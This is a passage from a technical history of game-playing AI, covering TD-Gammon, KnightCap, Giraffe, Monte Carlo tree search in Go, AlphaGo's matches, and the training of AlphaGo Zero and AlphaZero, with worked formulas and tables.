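Forty games are too few to prove much when dice affect the results. Robertie, a former world champion, also studied the program's play and estimated that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. Kit Woolsey, another of the world's top players, analysed dozens of its games and thought its positional judgement was far better than his own. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) states in its abstract that TD-Gammon surpasses the best human players when it uses shallow lookahead.

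Some of the improvement after version 1.0 was probably due to search. Baxter and colleagues tested a similar but weaker program and found that searching two plies instead of one gained it 0.25 points per game and changed its chosen move in 24% of positions. That gain is about as large as TD-Gammon's between versions 1.0 and 2.1, although a weaker network may benefit more from looking ahead.

TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For thirty years, nearly all experts had "slotted" with an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, moving a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point and risking a hit in return for a strong position if the opponent missed. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which TD-Gammon played out the alternatives thousands of times with different dice, and splitting the two rearmost checkers came out better. This evidence was slightly circular because it came from the program's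 own play, but a few top players tried the move and did well in tournaments. By 1995 slotting had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

### How much did the dice help?

Researchers soon tried the same method on chess, Go and Othello. In the late 1990s, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver wrote in *KnightCap* of "lingering disappointment" that nobody had repeated the backgammon result in these games.

Tesauro thought the dice had helped. They lead self-play into a wide variety of positions, whereas in a game without dice, a program playing itself may repeat much the same game and learn a strategy that works only against itself. The dice also help bring even random games to an end, so the network always gets a result to learn from. With dice, a small change in a backgammon position usually makes only a small change in the chance of winning, so the function the network has to learn is smoother.

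Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested how much of TD-Gammon's success was due to backgammon itself by replacing temporal-difference learning with a very crude method. They started with a network with 20 hidden units and all its weights at zero, made a copy with small random changes, and had the two play a few games. If the copy won clearly enough, they moved the original's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program by Tesauro, and their best network won about 45%.

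Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair concluded that temporal-difference learning had helped TD-Gammon but was not essential. They argued that it mattered more that the outcome of a backgammon game stays uncertain for so long. While the two sides can still hit each other, the chance of winning typically stays between about 15% and 85%, so the next move can nearly always improve or worsen a player's position. In many other games an early blunder settles the result, and the program learns nothing from later moves. Two copies of a chess program can also settle into drawing with each other, which cannot happen in backgammon.

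Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, replied by running his own 1992 networks against Pubeval. The one with 20 hidden units won 56% of its games. He equated the gap to between 400 and 550 rating points, about the distance from an average player to a world-class one. When he repeated the experiment with random changes, the network won 41%, and its weights had stayed so small that it acted as a plain weighted sum of its inputs. The learning method therefore clearly mattered for anything beyond the basics, though random changes to 4,000 weights would not get even that far in most games.

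### KnightCap and the sharpness of chess

A programmer can easily add randomness to chess by varying the moves or the starting positions, so dice cannot be the whole explanation. A harder problem is that chess is tactically sharp. TD-Gammon's estimates were often off by a tenth of a point or more, which is a lot at master level, but it usually ranked its options correctly because the positions looked alike and shared roughly the same error. In chess, positions that differ by only one pawn move can have very different values, because one of them may lose the queen.

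Chess programs deal with this by searching deeply, which requires a fast evaluation function. TD-Gammon scored about 20 positions to choose a move with a one-ply search. A full two-ply search requires scoring 20 × 21 × 20, or 8,400, positions. Deep Blue searched billions. Baxter and colleagues concluded that neural networks required too much computation for chess, and used a weighted sum as the evaluation function in their own program, KnightCap.

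Temporal-difference learning normally compares the positions that occur on the board, but KnightCap compared the positions at the end of the best line its search found from each of them. This trained the evaluation function on the kind of position it had to score. When KnightCap used the positions on the board instead, it gained only 200 rating points in 300 games.

KnightCap started with values for the pieces and zero for everything else, and played people and other programs on an internet chess server. Its rating in fast games rose from 1650 to about 2150 in 308 games over three days. (The companion paper gives 2110, within the margin of error of 50.) To stop it from learning to expect opponents' blunders, the researchers ignored any improvement that followed an opponent's move it hadn't predicted. Samuel had made a similar correction for the same problem. The starting values mattered a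 great deal. When every weight began at the value of a pawn, the program improved only from about 1250 to 1550 in more than 1,000 games.

A copy of KnightCap trained on 600 games of self-play scored just 11% against the one that had learned online. But 600 games is far fewer than TD-Gammon's 200,000, and the researchers did not randomise the moves. The experiment therefore shows only that a short run of repetitive self-play fails in chess. The chess program Meep later succeeded with self-play.

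With a learned opening book and several thousand features, KnightCap later reached 2400 to 2500 on another server, where ratings ran 200 to 250 points higher than on the first. It easily beat Crafty, a leading free chess program, when Crafty was limited to KnightCap's search depth, but faster programs that searched more deeply routinely crushed it.

### Waiting for faster computers

Plaat recalls that games researchers widely thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate to be useful, and that many master's students who tried them reached the same conclusion. Opinion changed after 2013, by which time graphics processors had made it practical to train a network to play Atari video games from screen pixels.

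Two years later Matthew Lai, a master's student at Imperial College London, tried again in chess. His program, *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015), evaluated positions with a neural network trained by self-play using KnightCap's learning method. A second network estimated how likely each move was to be the best, before any search. Out of about 35 legal moves, the best was among its top three 70% of the time. Giraffe used these probabilities to search likely lines more deeply, instead of cutting every line off at the same depth.

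Giraffe played at about the level of an International Master, a title that ranks below grandmaster and normally requires a rating of 2400. That put it in the top 2.2% of rated tournament players but far below the best engines. Yet Lai found that its evaluation function performed about as well as theirs, which contained thousands of lines of handcrafted rules. If so, most of the gap must have come from how fast and how well the engines searched.

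## AlphaGo and the combination of neural networks with tree search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more territory at the end wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. It combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, a method researchers had developed ten years earlier because the search used in chess did not work for Go.

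### Why chess methods failed

A Go player has about 250 moves to choose from in each position. Even with perfect move ordering, an alpha-beta search eight plies deep would have to score almost 8 billion positions. At Deep Blue's average speed, that would take about a minute, and a ten-ply search would take more than four hours.

But the size of the tree was probably not the main problem. *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* points out that Go on a 9 × 9 board has fewer legal positions than chess and a similar number of moves per position. Programs built like chess programs still could not beat experienced players on that board.

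Go programs lacked a good evaluation function. Counting material is a useful guide in chess, but in Go all stones are alike, and a player who is behind on territory often has a better strategic position that compensates. A stone can also affect a fight hundreds of moves later. In *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, Gelly and colleagues (2012) put the best handcrafted evaluations at beginner level. Chess programs avoid some bad evaluations by extending the search until the position is quiet, but most Go positions stay unsettled even when there is nothing to capture.

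### Judging a position by random games

A program can judge a position without an evaluation function by making random moves for both sides until the game ends, counting the score and repeating this many times. If Black wins 600 of 1,000 random games, the program estimates Black's chances at 60%. Random games are easy to run in Go because a move just puts a stone on an empty point, as *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) explains. According to *Monte Carlo Permutation Search* (2025), the first Go program to collect statistics this way was Gobble, in 1993.

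Random opponents miss good replies. Suppose a move wins unless the opponent finds one particular answer out of 100. A random opponent finds it in 1% of games, so the move appears to win 99% of the time, and playing more random games does not correct the error.

In 2006 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone dealt with this by storing results in a tree and using them to choose moves in later games. Once the strong reply has won a few games for the opponent, the program picks it more often, and the first move's average falls. This is Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS. Each round has four steps:

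1. The program moves down the stored tree from the current position, choosing moves that have done well or that it has hardly tried.
2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it plays quick, partly random moves to the end of the game. This is called a rollout.
3. It adds the result to the running totals of every position it passed through in the tree.
4. It adds the first new position to the tree.

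After thousands of rounds, the tree is deep along the promising lines and shallow everywhere else.

On the 9 × 9 board, Crazy Stone won 25% of its games against GNU Go, a program with handcrafted knowledge, when it had four minutes per game, and 36% when it had sixteen. It lost mostly through deep tactics and won by evaluating the whole board better. Coulom doubted that one tree covering the entire position would be reasonable on the full 19 × 19 board.

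In the same year, Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed a rule for the first step. They compared each position to a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler wants to play the best machine, but has to try the others to find out which one it is. Their algorithm, UCT, picks the move with the highest value of

W/n + C √(ln N / n)

where W is the number of wins the move has led to, n is how often the program has tried it, N is how often it has visited the position, and C is a constant. The second term is a bonus for neglected moves. With C = 1 and N = 100, the bonus is 0.68 for a move tried 10 times and 0.30 for a move tried 50 times.

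Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proved that UCT's probability of choosing a wrong move approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. On artificial game trees, UCT found the right move after examining about as many final positions as alpha-beta, while plain random sampling kept making mistakes. However, the proof gives no useful limit on how many rounds are needed, and a real game may require far too many.

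Go programs improved quickly anyway. Amateur players move up through the kyu ranks, which count down to 1 kyu, and then through the dan ranks, which count up from 1 dan. Each rank is worth about one handicap stone, a free extra stone for the weaker player. Gelly and colleagues report that the best older programs ranked at 6 kyu on a popular Go server. By the time of their article, the MCTS program Zen had reached 4 dan, nine ranks higher and in the top 5% of the server's ranked players. Programs had also beaten professionals, but only on the 9 × 9 board or with at least six handicap stones.

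UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, did not transfer well to chess. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) reports that it played worse than a shallow minimax search, even with a good evaluation function. UCT judges a position by averaging the results of the continuations it samples. This is most useful when most continuations of a good position turn out well, but in chess a single reply can lose the queen.

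MCTS programs also relied on more than random games. MoGo, one of the strongest, chose its rollout moves using patterns that experts had written. It also gave each new move a starting value, which its developers obtained at first from self-play and later from a mix of expert games and handcrafted knowledge. So before AlphaGo, programmers were already guiding the search with crude learned estimates of which moves were good. In December 2014, Clark and Storkey's *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* presented neural networks trained to predict experts' moves. The paper described the best MCTS programs of the time as very strong amateurs, but still behind professionals.

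### AlphaGo's networks

AlphaGo used convolutional networks, which had recently had great success at recognising images. Each layer applies small filters, mostly 3 × 3 points in AlphaGo's case, at every point of the board. A network that has learned to recognise a shape in one corner can therefore recognise it anywhere. Plaat describes how DeepMind trained the parts:

| Part | Training data | Use during a game |
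|---|---|---|
| Human-trained policy | About 30 million positions from strong players' online games | Suggests moves to search |
| Self-play policy | More than a million games against earlier versions of itself | None |
| Value network | 30 million positions from further self-play games | Scores positions |
| Fast rollout policy | Positions from human games | Plays games out to the end |

After three weeks of training, the policy trained on human games predicted the player's move 57% of the time on positions it had not seen. The previous record was 44%, according to DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*. Playing without search, the policy won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source MCTS program.

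DeepMind then improved a copy of this network by self-play. Training made all the moves it had played more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. One day of this raised its win rate against Pachi, a program that relied on search, to 85%, even though the network still used no search itself.

AlphaGo's value network predicted who would win from a given position if the self-play policy played both sides. The result of perfect play would have been the ideal target, but nobody has examples of it. The training set used only one position from each game. Neighbouring positions differ by a single stone and share the same result, so a network trained on many positions from each game could have memorised results instead of learning to judge positions.

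The fast rollout policy, which relied on small 3 × 3 patterns, predicted only 24% of human moves. But it chose a move in 2 microseconds, while the large policy network took 3 milliseconds, or 1,500 times as long.

People still supplied some Go knowledge. The networks' input consisted of 48 grids, which encoded the positions of the stones and much else, including how many empty points were next to each group, how many stones a move would capture, and whether a move would work in a "ladder", a forced chase across the board that can run for dozens of moves. People chose these features, as they had for Deep Blue, but did not decide how much each one was worth.

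### How AlphaGo chose what to search

UCT runs into a practical problem in Go. A move that the program has never tried has n = 0, which makes its bonus infinite, so the program has to try all 250 moves once before it tries any of them again. Covering every reply to every move takes 62,500 rounds. AlphaGo instead used the policy to decide which moves deserved attention first. At each position in the tree, it followed the move with the largest value of

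Q + c P √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the probability the human-trained policy gives it, and c is a constant. As before, n counts the visits to the move and N the visits to the position. Take c = 1 and N = 16, so that √N = 4:

| Move | P | n | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.6 × 4 / 11 = 0.22 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.48 | 0.3 × 4 / 6 = 0.20 | 0.68 |
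| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.1 × 4 / 2 = 0.20 | 0.90 |

The program explores C next because its one visit went well, although the policy gave it the lowest probability. If the second visit scores only 0.10, C's average drops to 0.40 and its total to 0.54, so the program goes back to A, which still has 0.72. If the second visit also goes well, the program keeps exploring C. The policy has the most influence at the beginning, and the results matter more as the visits add up.

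When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo scored it by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of a game the fast policy played from there to the end. If the prediction was 0.2 and AlphaGo won that game, which counts as 1, the score was 0.6. When its thinking time ran out, AlphaGo played the move it had visited most, since a high average from a few visits may be luck.

AlphaGo used an exploration constant, c, of 5. Earlier Go programs typically used values below 0.75, and MoGo did best with zero. These values are not directly comparable, because AlphaGo multiplies c by a probability that is tiny for most moves, but Plaat still considers the amount of exploration high.

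AlphaGo's search used the policy network trained on human games, even though the self-play policy was much stronger. Silver and colleagues suggested in their 2016 paper that the human-trained policy spread its probability over a wider range of good moves, while the self-play policy concentrated on a single move. Plaat finds the choice surprising and thinks it needs more study. As a result of this choice, self-play contributed to AlphaGo's moves only through the value network, and the search's candidate moves came from a network trained on human play.

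### What the parts contributed

Silver and colleagues also tested versions of AlphaGo with some of the networks switched off. Plaat interprets the results as showing that each of the three networks used in play added significantly to the program's strength and that they complemented one another. Rollouts still helped alongside the value network, even though a very weak policy played them. A rollout reaches the actual end of the game, so it can correct some of the value network's errors, while the value network was trained on much better play than the rollouts contain.

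AlphaGo needed a lot of hardware. The single-machine version used 48 processor cores and 8 graphics processors. A distributed version ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors and was about 200 Elo points stronger. Even so, it examined positions far more slowly than Deep Blue. A network that takes 3 milliseconds per position and evaluates one at a time can process about 330 positions a second, while Deep Blue averaged 126 million.

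Hassabis reported that AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games in a tournament against the other leading Go programs. That suggests a gap of roughly 1,000 Elo points or more.

In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026), Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell University, argues that AlphaGo consisted of "fairly standard pieces". She notes that imitation of experts, learning by self-play and MCTS all existed already, and that the new idea was to plug the learned networks into the search. Plaat also finds no single groundbreaking technology in AlphaGo. Even the combination looks less abrupt given that MoGo had already used learned starting values. But MoGo's values came from counting how often experts had played in the middle of a given pattern, while AlphaGo's networks took the whole board as input. AlphaGo also had something Go programmers had wanted for decades, a learned judgement of positions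 good enough to use alongside rollouts.

Whether this is a break therefore depends partly on whether one looks at the components or the results. Gelly and colleagues had already called MCTS "a new paradigm" in 2012, when it had only brought Go programs to strong amateur level.

### The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, behind closed doors in London and won 5–0. It was the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. But Fan was a 2 dan professional, well below the top rank of 9 dan, and AlphaGo improved considerably over the next five months.

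Lee Sedol was a 9 dan professional, and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, called him the top player of the past decade. He and AlphaGo played five games in Seoul from March 9 to 15, 2016, for a prize of $1 million. Each side had two hours per game, followed by three 60-second overtime periods. AlphaGo ran on many machines with 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. It won 4–1, losing only the fourth game. Experts had expected such a win to be at least ten years away.

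### Move 37

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where commentators almost unanimously agreed no human would have played. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before responding, and later lost the game. He said that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but that this move convinced him it was creative.

DeepMind's engineers found that the program had given the move an estimated probability of 1 in 10,000. As Dean explains, this estimate came from the policy trained on human games, so it reflects how likely a strong human player was to choose the move, not how likely the move was to be good or how likely AlphaGo was to play it.

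A program that only imitated people would almost never have played such a move, but AlphaGo's selection rule made it possible. If the version in Seoul kept c = 5, an untried move with P = 0.0001 had a bonus of 0.005 after 100 visits to the position and 0.05 after 10,000, so a long search would eventually try it. Good results from the value network and the rollouts would then bring the search back to the move until it had more visits than any other.

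The quality of the move is harder to judge. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), one insider recalls spending the next hour or two trying to work out what AlphaGo's plan could be. Yoo Changhyuk, a 9 dan professional commentating in Korean, said Lee lost because of mistakes he made in overtime, so move 37 may not have decided the game. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, nevertheless treats the move as a sign that AI was ready for real scientific problems. That is a lot to conclude from one move, but the move does show that a system trained partly on human games was not limited to human ideas.

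### The defeat in game 4

AlphaGo was in a good position for the first half of the fourth game. Then, on move 78, Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones. AlphaGo responded with a mistake and resigned after move 180. IT Brew's *where does alphago go now* (2025) recounts that David Silver, the lead researcher, cancelled the team's sightseeing for the next day to look for a bug. They found none, and team member Ioannis Antonoglou said that the bug was Lee's move.

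The rule that let AlphaGo find move 37 may also explain this loss. AlphaGo used the same human-trained policy to predict Lee's replies. If the policy rated move 78 as very unlikely, the search would have given the move few visits and could have missed its strength until Lee played it, a risk that alpha-beta cutoffs do not carry.

AlphaGo seemed to make a similar mistake on move 48 of the last game, according to the American commentator Michael Redmond, but recovered to win a close endgame. People have also beaten later Go programs, in one case over a whole series (PC Gamer, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*).

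### Ke Jie

Early in 2017 a stronger version, AlphaGo Master, beat leading professionals online, including Ke Jie of China, the world's top-ranked player. The two met again in Wuzhen on May 23, 25 and 27, and AlphaGo won all three games. According to a Taiwanese retrospective by 吳 (2026), *從擊敗棋王到攻克科學難題 DeepMind解密AI學習進化史*, Ke had once put his chances against the program at 60 to 70%. He was in tears towards the end of the last game. Later that year DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games.

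## AlphaGo Zero and learning Go without human games

DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. It began with random play and trained for three days on games against itself, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes a simpler design than AlphaGo's, with one network instead of separate policy and value networks, and no rollouts. The most important change was that AlphaGo Zero searched before every move of its training games, and its network learned from the results. AlphaGo's policy network had played its training games without search.

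### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a position and produces a policy, p, and a value, v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Its weights start out random. The program then repeats these steps:

1. It plays games against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 rounds of Monte Carlo tree search, using the policy to decide which moves to explore and the value to score the new positions it reaches.
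2. It converts the number of visits to each move into a probability, π, and draws its move at random from these probabilities.
3. When the game is over, it applies the scoring rules and labels every position with the result, z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
4. It trains the network on positions from the last 500,000 games, bringing p closer to π and v closer to z.
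5. It plays the next games with the improved network.

Each cycle consisted of 25,000 games, according to Plaat. Silver and colleagues explain in the AlphaZero paper that a new network took over the self-play only if it won 55% of its games against the best previous one. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the next network better examples to learn from.

### One training example

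A single loss function measures the errors in both outputs:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

- (z − v)² is the squared difference between the actual result z and the predicted result v.
- −π · log p measures how far the network's move probabilities p are from the search's probabilities π. For each move, the program multiplies π by the natural logarithm of p, then adds up the products and reverses the sign.
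- θ stands for all the network's weights, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. The small constant c sets how heavily the loss penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise its examples.

Suppose a position has three legal moves. The network gives A the highest probability, but the search finds a good reply to A and spends most of its visits on B.

| Move | p before training | Visits | π | p after training |
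|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 320 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.30 | 1,120 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.20 | 160 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The network's value for the position is 0.1, and the player to move goes on to win, so the first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second is

−(0.2 × log 0.5 + 0.7 × log 0.3 + 0.1 × log 0.2) = 0.14 + 0.84 + 0.16 = 1.14

which gives a loss of 1.95, leaving out the penalty on the weights. Now say that training raises the value to 0.3 and changes the policy to the numbers in the last column. The two terms fall to 0.49 and 0.93, for a total of 1.42. The second term can't go below 0.80, which it reaches when p equals π. (A single position would really change the network much less, since the same weights have to work for every other position too.)

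If the player had lost, training would have lowered the value, but it would still have moved the policy towards B. AlphaGo's self-play training made every move in a lost game less likely, even the good ones. AlphaGo Zero's training corrected the policy separately at every position, whoever won.

### Why search can teach the network

The network's policy assigns probabilities to the moves in a position without looking ahead. The search applies the same network to many later positions and combines the results, so it can find strong replies that the policy missed. Choosing moves with the search's probabilities therefore usually produces stronger play than using the network's own, and training the network to match the search is a form of policy improvement. The results of games played with search then indicate how good each position is under this stronger play.

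But the search depends on the network whose mistakes it is supposed to correct, so the program could in principle keep learning its own errors. One protection is that the rules determine the winner. If the network overrates certain positions, the program will aim for them and lose, and training will lower their estimated value. Late in a game, the search also reaches finished positions, which need no estimate. Accurate values can then spread from the end of the game towards the opening, as they did in TD-Gammon.

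If the policy gives a good move almost no probability, the search barely visits it and training then lowers its probability further, so the move could go undiscovered. AlphaGo Zero therefore adds random noise to the policy at the root of each search during self-play, so that the search may try any legal move. The program plays both sides, so the noise applies to the opponent's moves too.

None of this guarantees improvement. If the network misjudges all the positions in a search in the same way, averaging its evaluations won't correct the error. The two sides also share any blind spot, so if neither finds the refutation of a bad plan, the plan keeps winning and the results reinforce the mistake. The noise affects only positions that come up in the training games, so the program may never test a refutation that takes several unlikely moves in a row.

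The method also needs exact rules, so that the program can try out moves without playing them, and games that reach a clear result even when both sides play at random. Go meets both conditions. But the proof that UCT eventually finds the right move does not cover a search guided by a neural network that is itself learning from the search's results, so the evidence that this combination works is experimental.

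DeepMind's training avoided the swings in strength and sudden forgetting that had troubled earlier work. Plaat credits the very large number of games, the exploration in the search and the small training steps. He also thinks self-play is fast because a beginner first faces another beginner, and the problems get harder as the player improves. However, he notes that other groups needed a lot of tuning to reproduce the results, and that the reasons for DeepMind's published settings are not always clear.

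### The same loop in Hex

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) at University College London independently found the same method, which they called expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The search is the expert, and the network is an apprentice that learns to imitate the search and then helps improve it. The first version of their paper came out after DeepMind had submitted its own paper but before DeepMind published it.

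They used Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a grid of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite edges. With a 9 × 9 board and far less computing power, they could run several comparisons that help explain why the loop works.

One experiment compared a network trained to predict only the move the search chose with another trained to predict the share of the search's visits each move received. The two were about equally good at predicting the chosen move, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are almost equally good, the visit shares reflect that, whereas training on only the chosen move treats one as right and the other as wrong. Learning from visits also spreads the policy over several good moves, which may be why AlphaGo Zero, unlike AlphaGo, could search with a policy learned from self-play.

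In another comparison, a search guided by the network won 97% of games against the same search without the network, even though the guided search ran at half the speed. Doubling the rounds in the plain search produced a win rate of only 56%.

Anthony and colleagues also started from one trained network and continued training it either with expert iteration or with the kind of self-play training AlphaGo had used, which rewards the winner's moves. Expert iteration learned faster and reached a higher level, with little variation across five runs. They attribute its stability to the search, which considers several replies to each move and so does not tailor its plans to one opponent. This comparison is a cleaner test of learning from search than any match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo, because those programs differed in many other ways.

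Later apprentice networks, playing without search, comfortably beat the search-based experts from earlier in training. The networks had learned what those experts had to work out by searching at each move. How much the network improves at each step depends on how much better the search plays than the current network, and on how closely the next network can match the search.

The finished program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion, when both programs ran 10,000 rounds of search per move. A newer version of MoHex, about 250 points stronger on a larger board, was not available for testing. Anthony and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero's training took about 100,000 times as much computation as theirs.

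### Matches against earlier versions

DeepMind reported two training runs:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3 days | 40 days |
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Size of network | 20 blocks | 40 blocks |
| Opponent | AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | AlphaGo Master, which beat Ke Jie |
| Score | 100–0 | 89–11 |

Nearly all of these blocks are "residual" blocks, each of which adds the output of two layers to its input. This makes very deep networks easier to train. The pairing of networks with opponents follows a list of the released games in the forum thread *Deepmind announces AlphaGo Zero*. (Plaat writes that the team chose the smaller network for its tournament player, but that can't apply to the match against Master.)

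In both matches each side had two hours per game. The first AlphaGo Zero had surpassed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, while AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. AlphaGo Zero also played on a single machine with 4 TPUs, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

AlphaGo Zero used the four TPUs only to play matches. Training its network took 64 graphics processors at first, and the self-play games needed further computation. If games lasted about 200 moves, the first run required about 4.9 million × 200 × 1,600, or 1.6 trillion, rounds of search, which is about six million a second for three days. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million games. AlphaGo Zero needed vastly more games than a person does, so its training was fast mostly because its hardware was fast.

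DeepMind rated AlphaGo Lee at 3,739, Master at 4,858 and the 40-day AlphaGo Zero at 5,185. With a 327-point lead over Master, AlphaGo Zero would be expected to win 87% of their games, close to the 89% it actually won.

Master, one of AlphaGo Zero's opponents, already had the same kind of network and training loop, but it started from human games and kept AlphaGo's handcrafted input features and rollouts. About three quarters of the improvement from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero, 1,119 of 1,446 rating points, had therefore come before DeepMind stopped using human games.

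### Where the strength came from

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play program overtook it within 24 hours of training.

In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute the program's strength to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that self-play beats imitation alone. It does not show that learning from human games before self-play does lasting harm. Master was trained this way and lost to AlphaGo Zero, but its handcrafted features and rollouts may have contributed.

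In a second experiment, DeepMind compared separate policy and value networks with a single joint network, training them all on the same set of self-play games. The joint network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting the winner, and it made the program about 600 Elo points stronger. Part of Plaat's explanation is that a network with two tasks has to find features useful for both, which makes it less likely to memorise its examples.

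Residual blocks added about another 600 points over ordinary convolutional layers. Together, the two changes raised the rating by about as much as the difference between AlphaGo Lee and Master. Neither change involved new knowledge of Go, and residual networks came from image recognition.

In the third comparison, AlphaGo Zero played the network's preferred move without any search, which lowered its rating by around 2,000 Elo points. By the Elo formula, a player that far behind can expect about one win in 100,000 games. Nobody can measure so large a gap directly, so it has to be estimated from games against opponents of intermediate strength, but the effect of search is clearly very large.

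Even so, the network without search was about as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which used search and was rated at 3,144 by DeepMind. Training had therefore given the network a great deal of Go skill. But it still needed search to beat Master, and it had learned its policy from search. AlphaGo Zero replaced handcrafted knowledge and human examples, but it depended on search even more than AlphaGo had, because it used search in training as well as in play.

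### What it learned about Go

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured as many stones as it could, like a human beginner. After 19 hours, its play took account of which groups of stones could survive and balanced territory against influence over the rest of the board. In a game from 70 hours, several battles went on at once, and White won by half a point.

Its openings also changed during training. Go players study joseki, standard corner sequences that experts consider fair to both sides. AlphaGo Zero found many of these without having seen them, beginning with simple ones. At 10 hours it favoured a weak corner move, but at 47 hours it most often played the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the opponent's corner at the point three lines from both edges. Professionals play this sequence too, but *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that AlphaGo Zero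 later preferred a new variation.

AlphaGo Zero learned some skills in a different order from people. Beginners learn early to read ladders, the long forced chases for which AlphaGo had special input features, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training. Although a ladder is easy to explain in words, a network has to learn to follow it across the whole board.

The rediscovered joseki are some evidence that human opening theory was sound, because the program arrived at many of the same moves without access to that theory. The joseki it abandoned are harder to interpret. A sequence can drop out of self-play because it is bad, or because the program rated another slightly higher.

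### What people still supplied

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but its developers still gave it the rules of Go, which it used to generate legal moves, recognise the end of a game and work out the score. They also chose Monte Carlo tree search, designed the network and used an automatic method to tune the search settings.

The network's input consisted of 17 grids, compared with AlphaGo's 48. Eight showed the player's own stones in the current position and the seven before it, and eight showed the opponent's. The program needed this history because the rules forbid certain repetitions, which can't be identified from the current stones alone. The last grid showed which color was to move, which matters because White receives extra points for moving second. The program had no built-in rule against filling its own eyes, the protected empty points that keep a group alive, although avoiding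 this is among the most basic advice in Go.

DeepMind did build the symmetry of the board into AlphaGo Zero. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change how it plays, so every position has eight equivalent forms. DeepMind used all eight as training examples. During a search, the program also rotated or reflected each position at random before evaluating it, so that errors tied to one orientation would tend to cancel out.

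The convolutional layers suited Go for a similar reason, because its rules are the same everywhere on the board. Captures depend on neighbouring points, which small filters can easily detect. Silver and colleagues acknowledge in the AlphaZero paper that chess and shogi fit this design less well. Pawns move in only one direction, a queen can cross the whole board in one move, and rotating a chess position does not produce an equivalent one.

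## AlphaZero and one algorithm for chess, shogi and Go

In December 2017, two months after AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which applied almost the same training loop to chess and shogi as well as Go. In shogi, a player can put a captured piece back on the board as their own instead of moving. This makes the game tree larger than in chess, and shogi programs had only recently beaten human champions.

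Alpha-beta search had dominated chess and shogi for decades, and earlier chess programs that used Monte Carlo tree search or neural networks had been much weaker than the best engines. It was therefore far from obvious that a method built for Go would work for either game.

### What changed from AlphaGo Zero

Most of the changes removed assumptions specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning, because its games always had a winner, whereas AlphaZero's estimate allowed for draws. AlphaZero also did not use the extra training examples that AlphaGo Zero got from the board's symmetry, even in Go, where they would have been valid.

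AlphaZero also has a simpler training loop. It continually updates a single network and always uses the latest version for self-play, so a new network no longer has to beat the previous best before replacing it. Each move in training takes 800 rounds of search, half as many as before.

DeepMind had tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings for Go. For AlphaZero, it used the same settings and network design for all three games, except for the random noise that encourages exploration and, in the final version, the schedule for reducing the size of the training steps.

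### What stayed specific to each game

AlphaZero still needed exact rules, as AlphaGo Zero had. For each game, people also had to decide how to turn a position into numbers and the network's output into moves. Silver and colleagues list the formats they chose in their 2017 paper:

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 8 × 8 | 9 × 9 | 19 × 19 |
| Input grids | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Moves the output can express | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
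| Noise setting | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

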